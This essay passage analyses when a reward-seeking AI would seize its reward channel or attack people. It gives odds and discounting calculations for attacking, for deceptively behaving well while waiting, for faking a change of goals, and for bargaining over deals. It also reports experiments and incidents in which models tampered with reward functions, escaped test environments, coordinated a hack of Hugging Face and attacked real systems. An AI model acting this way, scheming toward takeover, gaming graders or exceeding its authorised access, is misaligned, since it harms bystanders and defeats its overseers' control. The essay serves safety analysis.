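In a 2025 essay on when to worry about AI systems seeking power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the choice down in a similar way. He imagines an employee considering hacking her company's payment system. She has about a 50 percent chance of getting away with $10 million, but would then have to live on the run. Her decision depends on what Carlsmith calls satisfaction (how happy she is in her job), ambition (how much she wants the money), inhibition (how much she dislikes lying and stealing) and failure aversion (how much she fears getting caught).

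For the agent with γ = 0.999 and h = 0.001, satisfaction is the 500 units of reward it can expect if it keeps quiet, ambition is the 1,000 it would have after a victory, and failure is worth 0. It has no inhibition, since lying and violence don't change the number on the camera. It would therefore need a 50 percent chance of winning for an attack to be worthwhile. If training had left it with a dislike of violence equivalent to losing 200 units of reward, it would need a 70 percent chance.

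Carlsmith calls power-seeking "easy" if an attempt is highly likely to succeed, and "non-easy" if it has a real chance but not a high one. A person might get away with robbing the local drugstore, but most people's incentives would be very different if they were almost sure to succeed. The odds also matter for the agent with γ = 0.999. With a 99 percent chance of winning, it attacks at every level of risk in the table, but with a 40 percent chance, it attacks at h = 0.01 and keeps quiet at h = 0.001.

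Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI takeover mostly assume an AI that can win easily and in many ways. Such an AI can disregard the consequences of failure, and if it dislikes one route to power, it can take another. Without that assumption, one has to show both that power would be useful to the AI and that trying to get it is better than the AI's best peaceful option.

A reader commenting on Carlsmith's earlier post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* objected that this kind of argument would also apply to humans, who already live among powerful people who don't fully share their values. If that alone gave everyone a reason to take over by force, history would contain far more attempts.

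The threshold partly explains this. Most people who might try to seize power have poor odds and a lot to lose, and many also have scruples. The human record suggests that an agent that wants only reward would keep the peace while its odds were poor. But because such an agent would have no scruples, the record is little help in predicting what it would do once its odds were good.

### Behaving well until it is stronger

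People have less reason to switch off an agent that still does honest work than one that has covered its camera, because they could find the covered camera. If γ = 0.999 and honest work earns 0.9 per step, with a 0.0001 risk per step that people switch the agent off for good, honest work is worth about 818. Seizing the reward and keeping quiet, with a risk of 0.001 per step, is worth only 500. The agent would need an 82 percent chance of winning for an attack to be better than honest work. If honest work earned only 0.5 per step, it would be worth 455, and quiet seizure would be better than honest work.

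Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that hides its intentions and gathers the power it needs while it waits for a workable plan to take over. They argue that the mere prospect of one day seizing control of its reward gives the agent a reason to preserve itself and deceive people now. It might gain so much from the takeover that it wouldn't pursue reward beforehand "except as a deceptive tactic to avoid raising suspicion".

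This would change how people should interpret good performance. The agent would still do good work and collect its reward, but it would do the work to keep people's trust.

Whether an agent would think this way depends on how patient it is. With γ = 0.999999, a permanently secure reward is worth a million, and the next 1,000 steps of full reward are worth about 1,000. The agent would give up the reward from those steps to raise its chance of eventual success by slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point. With γ = 0.999, the next 1,000 steps make up 63 percent of the total discounted reward it could get, so it wouldn't neglect them.

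Bengio and colleagues also assume that an agent gets much less reward from honest work than from seizing its reward channel, because honest work is rewarded only when it satisfies a request, while a seized channel delivers the maximum reward at every step. That may be true of many systems, but if honest work already yielded 0.9 of the maximum per step and was no riskier, even a perfectly safe takeover would increase the agent's total reward by only about a ninth.

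Ring and Orseau had suggested that their goal-seeking agent might likewise look for a safe state in the real world before it started faking its observations.

A long wait also requires the agent to behave coherently enough to carry out its earlier plan, which Carlsmith lists among the conditions for dangerous power-seeking. Developers may retrain a model several times while it waits, and each round could change its goals. A system with no memory between tasks would have to arrive at the same plan each time.

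### How long would it wait?

Suppose that an agent with γ = 0.999 has seized its reward, that h = 0.001, and that it has a 60 percent chance of winning. Attacking now is worth 600, which is better than the 500 it gets by keeping quiet forever. But it could also wait for one step and then attack. It would get 1 for that step, and then have a 0.999 chance of still holding the channel. If its odds didn't change, waiting would be worth

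1 + 0.999 × 0.999 × 600 = 599.8,

so the delay would cost it 0.2. An extra percentage point on its chance of winning is worth about 10. An improvement of about 0.02 percentage points per step is therefore enough to justify the delay.

The better the agent's odds of winning become, the faster they must keep improving for waiting to be worthwhile, because the agent has more to lose if people find the paper first. At a 90 percent chance of winning, the odds must improve by about 0.08 percentage points per step. If they improved by a steady 0.05 points per step, the agent would do best to wait about 300 steps, until they reached 75 percent, and then attack. At the start, this plan is worth about 637, compared with 600 for attacking immediately. Waiting also gives people a 26 percent chance of restoring the intended setup before the attack.

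In this model, an agent that looks further ahead can be less willing to wait. With γ = 0.999999 and the same risk and odds, it needs an improvement of about 0.06 points per step to make waiting worthwhile, three times as much. The reward it collects while waiting is trivial compared with what it would lose if people restored the channel, so it wants to end the risk sooner. Such an agent has more reason to do its waiting before it seizes anything, when people have less to discover.

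Rising suspicion is one of several things that could cut the wait short. If h rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the agent with γ = 0.999 and a 60 percent chance of winning needs that chance to improve by 0.57 percentage points per step, nearly 30 times as much as before, for waiting to be worthwhile.

Rival AI systems could also make waiting riskier. Carlsmith points out that even the most capable AI would face pressure from increasingly powerful AIs at other projects, and that its own developer might use earlier models to monitor it and strengthen security. If these pressures were lowering the agent's odds of success, it would have no reason to delay an attack that was already worthwhile. An agent with poor odds wouldn't attack just because its odds were getting worse, but it might if the rivals also threatened its reward.

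A planned replacement could have the strongest effect. If people are certain to replace the agent in 500 steps, keeping quiet is worth only 316 to it, and the threshold for attacking falls from 50 to 32 percent. The threshold is 9 percent with 100 steps left and 0.1 percent on the last step. Just before its replacement, even an agent with almost no chance of winning would have a reason to attack, because it would have almost nothing left to lose. This doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about reward within an episode that ends before the replacement. For agents that care about later reward, developers would do well to treat the days before a replacement as more dangerous, and to limit the old system's abilities before it learns the date.

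### Attempts with no chance of success

All these calculations assume that the agent can judge its own chances. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that AI models may bid for power with no plausible chance of success. Training can give a model a tendency to seek power that doesn't serve any further goal. The same model may be very good at tasks with a clear test of success, such as hacking, but bad at judging whether a step helps a larger plan. It could then succeed at a dangerous step in a plan that was never going to work, such as breaking into a power company's computers with no realistic idea of what to do next.

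Taylor's models seek power partly for its own sake, whereas an agent that has seized its reward seeks power only to protect that reward. But that agent could misjudge its chances too. If it has γ = 0.999, faces a restoration risk of 0.001, and believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning when the true figure is 1 percent, it will give up a position worth 500 for a gamble worth 10. People would probably win, but the attempt might do a lot of damage first.

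Taylor concludes that this danger will arrive earlier than the danger from AIs that seek power rationally. He recommends putting more effort into option control, Carlsmith's term for limiting what an AI can do instead of relying on its goals. The recommendation seems right, particularly for misguided attempts, because deterrence works by making an attack a bad choice, and an agent that can't tell a good choice from a bad one may attack anyway.

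Running more copies of a model can also make an attack more likely. If 1,000 copies each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of misjudging its odds of success badly enough to attack, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so it may be more likely that either none attacks or many do.

### What good behaviour would show

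Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that an AI is only waiting for an opportunity, and they watch it for a year. An honest AI would behave well throughout. If a waiting AI had an 80 percent chance of doing the same, a clean year would lower their estimate only to about 8 percent. If it had just a 5 percent chance, the estimate would fall to about half a percent. If it was certain to behave well all year, the estimate would stay at 10 percent.

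Good behaviour is strong evidence that an AI is not an impatient or careless agent seeking control of its reward, but weak evidence that it is not a patient and capable one, which is the kind that the argument about a threat to humanity concerns. People could learn more by giving the AI an apparent opportunity to seize its reward, but only if the AI believes the opportunity is real and good enough to take.

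A clean record also reflects the conditions at the time. An agent that did not attack when it had a 5 percent chance of winning might attack after a government put it in charge of weapons or power stations. The record would still show that the earlier safeguards were good enough to make honest work its best option, and people would have had a year of useful work from it.

### Would failed attempts give warning?

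If agents attack as soon as their odds pass the threshold, many will lose. An agent that attacks at slightly better than even odds fails almost half the time, and one that attacks with a 9 percent chance of winning fails 91 percent of the time. Nearly all of Taylor's misguided attempts would fail. People might therefore see several failed attacks before they faced an agent that could win. But they might see none if progress were so fast that the first agent to attack could win easily, or if agents with improving odds all waited.

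A failure is useful as a warning only if people survive it and stay in control. Carlsmith distinguishes between local vulnerability, where an AI could, for example, interfere with its own training but couldn't go on to take over the world, and global vulnerability, where recovering from a failure might be impossible. The most useful warnings would come while vulnerability was still local.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents from OpenAI coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to seize power. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. She writes that it felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier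 to a full AI takeover.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. They say OpenAI's first public account, which came only at the end of July, made the events sound much less serious than they were. A more capable group of agents could have done a great deal before the public was warned.

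AI agents' failed attempt to cheat on a test changed the mind of the economist Joshua Gans, who had argued that society should wait for evidence of serious harm before slowing AI down. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) writes that this evidence has now arrived, much faster than he had imagined. Steckler agrees that such incidents deserve serious concern, but doubts that they are early signs of a military takeover. Both positions are reasonable, because the attempt shows that agents will break rules to get a better score, but not how they would behave if they could defeat an army.

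Developers who catch a model trying to seize its reward could also draw the wrong lesson. If they simply train the next model not to do the same, it may no longer want to seize its reward, or it may wait for better odds. In either case, it would behave equally well for some time.

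## Could people make peace by letting it keep its reward?

If an agent has seized control of its reward channel, people could try to avoid a conflict by letting it keep that control. They would promise not to interfere with the channel, and might put the memory cell that stores the reward in a locked room with its own power supply. In return, the agent would work for them, or at least not harm them.

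### A cheap offer

If the reward can't exceed 1 per step, people can give the agent everything it wants by leaving its reward at 1 and supplying power to its computer. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, discusses compensating "schemers", AIs that secretly work against their developers, for cooperating instead. In a comment on the post, a reader argues that AIs with a limited use for resources would want very little in return for cooperating, so people would waste a great deal by not making them a credible offer.

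The model of restoration risk shows how much a concession might achieve. Suppose an agent has γ = 0.999 and expects no reward after restoration. If the risk of restoration is 0.001 per step, the agent will attack when its chance of winning is better than 50 percent. If a promise cuts the risk to 0.00001 per step, the value of keeping the peace rises from 500 to 990, out of a possible 1,000, and the agent would need about a 99 percent chance of winning to justify an attack.

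An agent surer of victory than that still gains by attacking. With a 99.9 percent chance of winning, an attack is worth 999, or 9 more than peace. Cutting the risk to 1 in a million would only raise the threshold to 99.9 percent. A more patient agent is harder to satisfy. With γ = 0.999999, a risk of 1 in 100,000 gives a threshold of only 9 percent, and people would have to cut the risk to 1 in 100 million to raise it to 99 percent.

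These thresholds assume that victory makes the reward perfectly safe. An agent that still relied on people for repairs could have much less to gain by attacking them.

An agreement that deters every agent except those almost certain to win could also leave people with less warning. A reader raised this objection to a proposal by Forethought, a research organization, for risk-averse AIs that would prefer deals to rebellion. The reply was that paying an AI to reveal its own misalignment would give people a similar warning without the damage of a failed rebellion. This doesn't work if the AI accepts the payment but hides what else it wants.

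### The commitment problem

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why states fight costly wars when they could agree on a settlement that reflects the likely result. Stastny and colleagues apply his three answers to people and AIs. Each side may have private information about its strength and a reason to bluff. The two sides may want something they can't divide, though this is probably rare. Or they may be unable to commit to an agreement that both would prefer to war. Stastny and colleagues consider this commitment problem the main obstacle.

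In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that either side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect, on average, 40 percent of the resources from fighting, so both would prefer an even split, which gives each 50 percent.

But suppose that the AI will soon be strong enough to have a 90 percent chance of winning. It could then expect 72 percent from a war, so it would accept no deal that left people more than 28 percent. People would do better to fight now for an expected 40 percent, even though a lasting even split would give them 50. The AI could promise never to use its future strength, but it would have a reason to break that promise once it was strong.

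Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of the growing power of Athens. An agent that wants only a bounded reward is easier to bargain with, because it doesn't need a bigger share of the world as it gets stronger. But it might still become sure enough of victory to attack for the last 1 percent of its reward.

### Can people bind themselves and their successors?

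Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property, and the owner can delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, as rational players would, each gets 1,000.

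"AI Rights for Human Safety" considers giving AIs a legal right not to be switched off, deleted or reprogrammed, which resembles a promise to leave the reward channel alone. The paper argues that this right probably wouldn't keep the peace, partly because it would be a transfer in which the AI gains only what people lose. If people get 3,999 by exploiting an AI that obeys and 3,000 by leaving it alone, no transfer works. People would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make obeying better for it than attacking, and would then have less than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone.

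This objection is much weaker for an agent with a bounded reward. If a protected cell is worth 1,001 to the agent and people give up 10 to provide it, they keep 3,989 and both sides prefer the deal. People would give up more if the agent occupied a data centre whose owner wanted it for a better model.

Salib and Goldstein also object that people could repeal the right later. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that the people who make the offer may have no authority over their successors. An AI company can't bind a future government, and one reader commented that governments would take an "extremely grim view" of companies negotiating with AIs they know to be misaligned. If each step lasts a day, an agent with γ = 0.999 needs the promise to hold for several years, and one with γ = 0.999999 has a horizon of about 2,700 years.

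Even moderate doubt makes the offer much less effective. Suppose the agent with γ = 0.999 is 90 percent sure that people will keep their word, and expects a restoration risk of 0.01 if they don't. Peace is then worth about 900, so the agent would attack if its chance of winning were better than 90 percent. If it is 50 percent sure that people will keep their word, that threshold falls to 54 percent.

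Stastny and colleagues suggest that people can make up for such doubts by offering more. That can't work if the agent's reward is already at its maximum, so people would have to make their promise more believable. The post proposes a foundation whose trustees would hold payments for AIs and represent their interests, so that an AI wouldn't have to trust the company that made it. A similar foundation could own the building that holds the memory cell. People could go further and give the agent the only key, but then they would have no easy way to respond if it broke the agreement.

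### Can the agent check the promise?

An agent that has seized its reward can't learn what people plan to do next year by reading the number in its memory cell. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, warns that AIs are very vulnerable when they try to work out what is true, because people control so much of what they learn. Developers can train a model on invented documents until it believes them, or test it in a simulated emergency. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) compares this to the boy who cried wolf, since a model that has met many fake situations has little reason to believe a genuine offer.

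The taxonomy offers more hope for AIs capable enough to be dangerous. Such an AI would probably be doing AI research inside a company, and would need accurate knowledge of the field to do it well. It would therefore know how hard it is to implant a false belief, and could test this by trying to deceive a copy of itself. But developers could falsify those tests, and the taxonomy acknowledges that current models have no information channel that is secure from their developers. The taxonomy suggests halting some research on implanting beliefs, although developers also use that research in safety tests.

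Finnveden and two collaborators have proposed that companies use an "honest" tag to mark real situations, including real offers, and that they compensate AIs they deceive during safety tests. The tag would be useful only if companies never put it on a fake offer, even to test how a model would respond.

### Would the agent keep its side?

A contract not to attack would be worthless after a successful attack because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, there might be no working court left to enforce it. The agent would need some other way to commit itself not to attack later.

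*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AI might change its own goals. In the paper's story, an AI that wants only paperclips has alarmed its programmers, who may switch it off. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but they would realize that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its goals to give half the weight to paperclips and half to what the programmers want, because it expects to make more paperclips if they let it keep running.

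An agent that has seized its reward could reason in the same way. Suppose people who fear the agent have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding its reward channel at each step, but would cut that chance to 1 in 100,000 if the agent also came to care about their safety. Changing its goals would raise its expected reward from 500 to 990, so the agent would prefer changing them to attacking unless its chance of winning was above 99 percent.

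Miller and colleagues add that the change helps only if other people or machines can see it. The agent would do even better by faking the change, if it could get away with it. It might also really change, but hide a program that later restores its old goals. The changed agent would then have reason to search for that program, and people would have reason to doubt that the search had succeeded. An AI that is by far the most powerful agent in its environment wouldn't need to change at all, so people would have to get and verify the change while they still had enough power to give the AI a reason to make it.

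The taxonomy rates an AI's promise not to take over as less valuable than useful work or evidence of misalignment, because people can't easily check whether the AI is keeping it. For example, an AI might point out one flaw in a company's security and keep quiet about another.

### Many small trades instead of one big promise

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then trade a vaccine for some computing power, and a court could enforce the bargain because the stakes would be so small. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and an attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have got from a successful surprise attack.

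They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed. But if each side values each trade at 0.999 times the one before (γ = 0.999), even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and the surprise attack remains the better choice. In this example, trade is better only if γ is above 0.9994. So although an impatient agent may be easy to satisfy with reward, the prospect of distant profits gives it little reason not to attack.

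Trade also assumes that the AI wants things people can sell. An agent with a secure, bounded reward may want only electricity, spare parts and repairs. Trading these could still be enough to keep the peace if the agent can't get them more safely by force. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would fail with an AI that risked almost nothing in a war and had no use for human labour. They suggest that people could prolong the balance by preparing to respond to an attack by destroying something the AI needs, such as the world's capacity to make advanced chips. This could make victory worth less to an agent that needed replacement chips to keep its reward safe.

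### Getting work out of a satisfied agent

Even if the peace held, people might get nothing else from the agreement, because the agent would receive full reward whether or not it did any work. Threatening to cut off an idle agent's reward would bring back the restoration risk that people had promised to remove.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), by Alex Mallen, proposes a compromise for AIs that haven't yet seized anything. Developers would guarantee the AI nearly everything it wants that takes few resources to provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. They would also give it a small bonus for good work.

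For example, an AI might get a reward of 0.99 for any task on which nobody catches it cheating, and up to 0.01 more for doing the task well. If it gets 1 for cheating unnoticed and 0 for getting caught, it has no reason to cheat as long as the chance of getting caught is above 1 percent. An AI that expected only 0.5 from honest work would cheat unless that chance was above 50 percent.

A pure maximizer would still work for the last 0.01 of reward, but a real model might not. Mallen suggests that reward may motivate a model to try again after its code has failed ten times, and a satisfied model might give up sooner. Developers could train it to keep trying, but this might also teach it to care more about that last 0.01 and less about losing the guaranteed reward.

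Satisfying the AI might improve its work on tasks that people can't check. An AI that mostly wants to help might do more honest safety research if it no longer had to worry about its score. But Mallen compares a reward-seeking AI to a hungry dog, which obeys its trainer while the trainer controls the food but loses interest when it finds food elsewhere.

Whether this would work depends on what else the AI wants. If 90 percent of its motivation is for reward and 10 percent is for power, satisfying its desire for reward could leave its desire for power to determine what it does, although the AI would still have its guaranteed reward to lose.

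### Does paying one agent encourage others?

An AI that gets a reward of 0.5 per step for honest work has a reason to seize its reward channel if it learns that people gave a protected, full reward to another AI that seized its own. Transformer describes a similar problem with paying for confessions. If a company offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence that a model has schemed, the model might scheme, keep the evidence and sell it.

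Miller and colleagues note that an agent can discourage blackmail by visibly changing its goals so that it hates giving in. People can't change their goals that way. They could pass a law against paying blackmailers, but they would have to define blackmail, which Miller and colleagues find difficult. For example, an agent that won't accept less than $80 of a shared $100 looks like a blackmailer, but a barista who won't sell a latte for less than $3.95 does not.

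Mallen's proposal largely avoids the problem because it rewards AIs for not fighting, which leaves them little to gain by seizing their reward. The proposal works best if developers adopt it before any AI makes a threat. If people made concessions only after a seizure, later AIs would learn that they could gain by seizing their reward.

### One episode or forever?

An agent that cares only about reward within the current episode is much easier to satisfy than one that wants reward forever.

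| | Reward within one episode | Reward forever |
|---|---|---|
| What people have to provide | Full reward before the episode ends | A safe channel for as long as the agent values the future |
| When the agent knows they have paid | By the end of the episode | Never completely |
| Who has to keep the promise | The present developers | Their successors too |
| What a takeover could add | The rest of one episode's reward | Protection for all later reward |

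The taxonomy recommends offering AIs things that they can verify immediately and people can't take back. Reward for a single task meets both conditions, unlike a promise of endless reward. Mallen points out that developers could even satisfy an AI that wants its reward to change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They could change the weights of a copy they never use, as long as the AI doesn't care which copy does the real work.

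An agent that cares only about reward within the episode isn't automatically safe. Carlsmith expects it would plausibly try to seize control of the reward process if this brought more reward within the episode. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) notes that separate copies of a reward-seeking model generally don't share a goal, which makes them easier to defend against, but warns that vastly superhuman ones would still pose an enormous risk. Suppose people guaranteed an agent a reward of 0.99 out of a possible 1. If it could take over within the episode with a 99.9 percent chance of success, it would still do so to get the remaining 0.01.

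Mallen warns that a model's short-term preferences may turn into longer-term ones while it is in use. A guarantee for each task would not satisfy an AI that had begun to care about next year.

### Offers to real models

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, tested whether a deal would stop a model from lying to them. As Transformer reports, they gave Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks it didn't want to do. In one version, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But offering money changed the model's behaviour no more than letting it take its objections directly to Fish.

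The experiment is evidence that an offer can make a model more open about its objections. It doesn't show that payment caused the change, or that a model with a real chance of seizing its reward would accept a deal instead.

Mallen tried a smaller test on Claude 4.6 Opus, with a history question as the task. The model could choose either a guaranteed $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it refused to choose. It generally denied having preferences. Mallen doesn't assume this is true, because the model may have thought that admitting to them would count against it. An AI that wanted reward would have the same reason to deny it, so developers might not know what to offer until they had earned its trust.

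## What have AI models trained to chase reward done so far?

Researchers have watched what language models do when cheating would get them a better score, because asking a model whether it wants reward reveals little. Developers first train these models to predict text and then train them further with rewards. The models are far less capable than the agent in Cohen's argument, but their behaviour is evidence about whether this training leads a model to tamper with its reward, and whether a model that tampers also resists people.

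### From flattery to editing the reward

In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In the first tasks it could score well by echoing the user's political views, and in later ones by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave it access to what appeared to be code from its own training, including a reward function that it could edit. Although they had never trained it to edit a reward function, it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful made no such attempt in 100,000 trials, whereas the first model's rate would have produced about 137 cases.

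The difference is too large to be chance, but many of the cases were more innocent than they sound. The reward function always returned −10, and readers of the samples found that the model often took this for a bug. It reasoned that nothing could learn from a constant reward, changed the code and told the user. One reader checked 25 samples and judged that the model seemed to have a bad motive in 14, and that only 6 were both fairly clearly malign and hidden from the user. By that count, the true rate of deliberate tampering would be roughly a quarter to a half of the published rate. The researchers later added a note to the paper that the model's reasoning sometimes looked benign or confused. The setup was also artificial, since they had told the model that it was in training and given it a private scratchpad for its plans.

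In one sample, the model set its reward to 15 and then typed nonsense, because any output would now earn full reward. It later returned to the original task and did nothing to protect its new reward. One confused model is weak evidence, but this behavior is closer to that of the idle machine in the Lebowski theorem than to that of an agent guarding a camera.

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a more realistic experiment. They trained a model in coding environments taken from the company's real training, where it could cheat, and it learned to do so, as they expected. It also began to fake agreement with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When they used it as a coding assistant, it attempted sabotage, including in the code for the study itself. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by MIRI, notes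 that further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

In one simple remedy, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but its other misbehaviour disappeared. Rogero cautions that this method has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works. Still, the result suggests that a model's motives depend on more than which actions earn reward, because the same cheating led to different behaviour when the model had permission.

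### A reward-seeker that stops at the end of the episode

Anthropic researchers tried a larger version in September 2026. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, in 80 production environments where they knew it could cheat. They wanted to see what an ordinary training run might produce if a developer made little effort to prevent cheating. They call the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

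Hacker-Opus learned to cheat and then behaved much worse in other settings. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its closed environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

Three of the simulations drew on real incidents. In one, the researchers told Hacker-Opus that it had access to the real internet and was not allowed to attack anything outside the test. It attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. In another, it looked for the answer key and also tried to take over the grader, which is the closest any of these experiments came to an AI taking control of its own reward. In the third, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered an attack and stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus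 checked that the target appeared real, then attacked it.

The model this training started from never made an unauthorized attack, so the researchers tentatively concluded that cheating during training is a plausible risk factor for the real incidents. That seems reasonable, though the comparison can't show that such cheating caused any particular incident.

The researchers describe Hacker-Opus as a model that seeks reward within the current episode. They found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond that episode. While misbehaving, it expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. But it appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader or no way to score well by misbehaving.

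This is the most important result so far for the argument that an AI in control of its own reward might act against humanity. Hacker-Opus has a motive to seize its reward and is willing to harm outsiders, but it doesn't seem to look far enough ahead to care whether people restore the intended setup next week.

This negative result could be wrong. Ordinary alignment tests gave little sign that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus, even though it was willing to attack other companies, so more specialized tests might miss a desire to survive. But an agent hiding a long-term plan would have had good reason not to attack anyone in front of its developers. Hacker-Opus attacked openly and wrote down why, so the absence of longer-term goals from its reasoning is better evidence that it had none than it would be if the model had behaved well.

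### Harm done for a score

The real incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, in which an AI agent must break into a practice system and retrieve secret data. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents separately on a very hard test of this kind. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and organized themselves into a hierarchy. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

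Most of the attackers wanted information that would help them fool the automatic scorer, not the answers themselves, which they already had a way to work out. They thought the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. Their target was therefore the process that turned their work into a score. This is closer to seizing a reward channel than ordinary cheating is, although they wanted to pass a test, not to keep control of the channel afterwards.

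The agents often recognized that attacking a real company had nothing to do with their assignment, and most kept going. None of them alerted OpenAI. But they had some scruples. One refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", though it continued to use the access it had gained. Another dropped a plan to contact a real person after a fellow agent objected. An agent that cared only about its score would have judged these steps only by how they affected that score.

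Some agents also risked failing their own test so that the group could learn something, and several ended their runs early. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That agent might have acted because it had nothing left to lose, but that doesn't explain why it would help the others. The sacrifices are evidence that these agents weren't purely maximizing their own reward. They also give us less reason to hope that copies with separate rewards would be rivals, because these agents cooperated even when it didn't help their own scores.

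Conclusions about the agents' motives are provisional. Axios reports that the outside investigators saw only a small part of the episode and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the data, and that these analysis agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its own models. In each, the model was told in its test instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and it broke into real systems. The company blamed recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that let it carry on. Claude Mythos 5, for example, kept insisting that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer evidence,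 the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. It also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. However, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of the 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, unlike in the four earlier incidents.

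These incidents support one part of Cohen's reasoning, that an agent may harm people simply because their welfare doesn't affect its score. But the people harmed were bystanders who weren't trying to take anything away from the agents, so the incidents are little evidence of what the agents would do to someone who tried.

### Does training produce agents that want reward?

A model can cheat without aiming for reward. Turner makes this point on his website, TurnTrout, to readers who think that widespread cheating has refuted *Reward is not the optimization target*. He distinguishes specification gaming, such as writing a program that just returns the answers the tests expect, from reward optimization, in which a model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He argues that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming. He counts the 2024 experiment as evidence for this,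 because the model almost never edited its reward function even though training had nudged it towards doing so.

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* suggests a test for whether an agent is a reward optimizer. Suppose an agent gets reward for eating pizza. It is a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. Turner expected that most agents would not make that choice. In his view, reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and the agent need not treat it as a goal.

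One argument for this view is that people have a reward system in the brain, yet most don't devote their lives to stimulating it. Cohen replied in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that the comparison works only if people learn all their goals from reward, but people feel attracted to others before any experience has rewarded that attraction. Cohen suspects that inborn instincts also stop people from seeking pleasure through pointless shortcuts, such as chewing food and spitting it out when they are full. An agent trained by reward alone would have no such instincts.

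This is a good reply about an agent that starts from nothing, but language models have absorbed a vast amount of human writing about what is worth doing before they receive their first reward. That writing may restrain them much as instincts restrain people. Their training text also includes claims that clever AIs chase reward, and Turner now thinks a model might come to see itself as one of those AIs and chase reward too.

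Turner has also withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments. He had reasoned that an agent was very unlikely to want reward above all else, because its main goals form early in training, before it knows anything about reward. But language models already know what reward is when that training begins. He therefore considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

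The two sides also have different kinds of agent in mind. Turner's essay covers training methods that make rewarded actions more likely without building any model of where reward comes from. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of methods. Cohen's agent is designed to plan for reward. Language models mostly undergo the kind of training Turner describes, but a model that reasons at length about what its grader will reward is doing in words some of the same planning as Cohen's agent.

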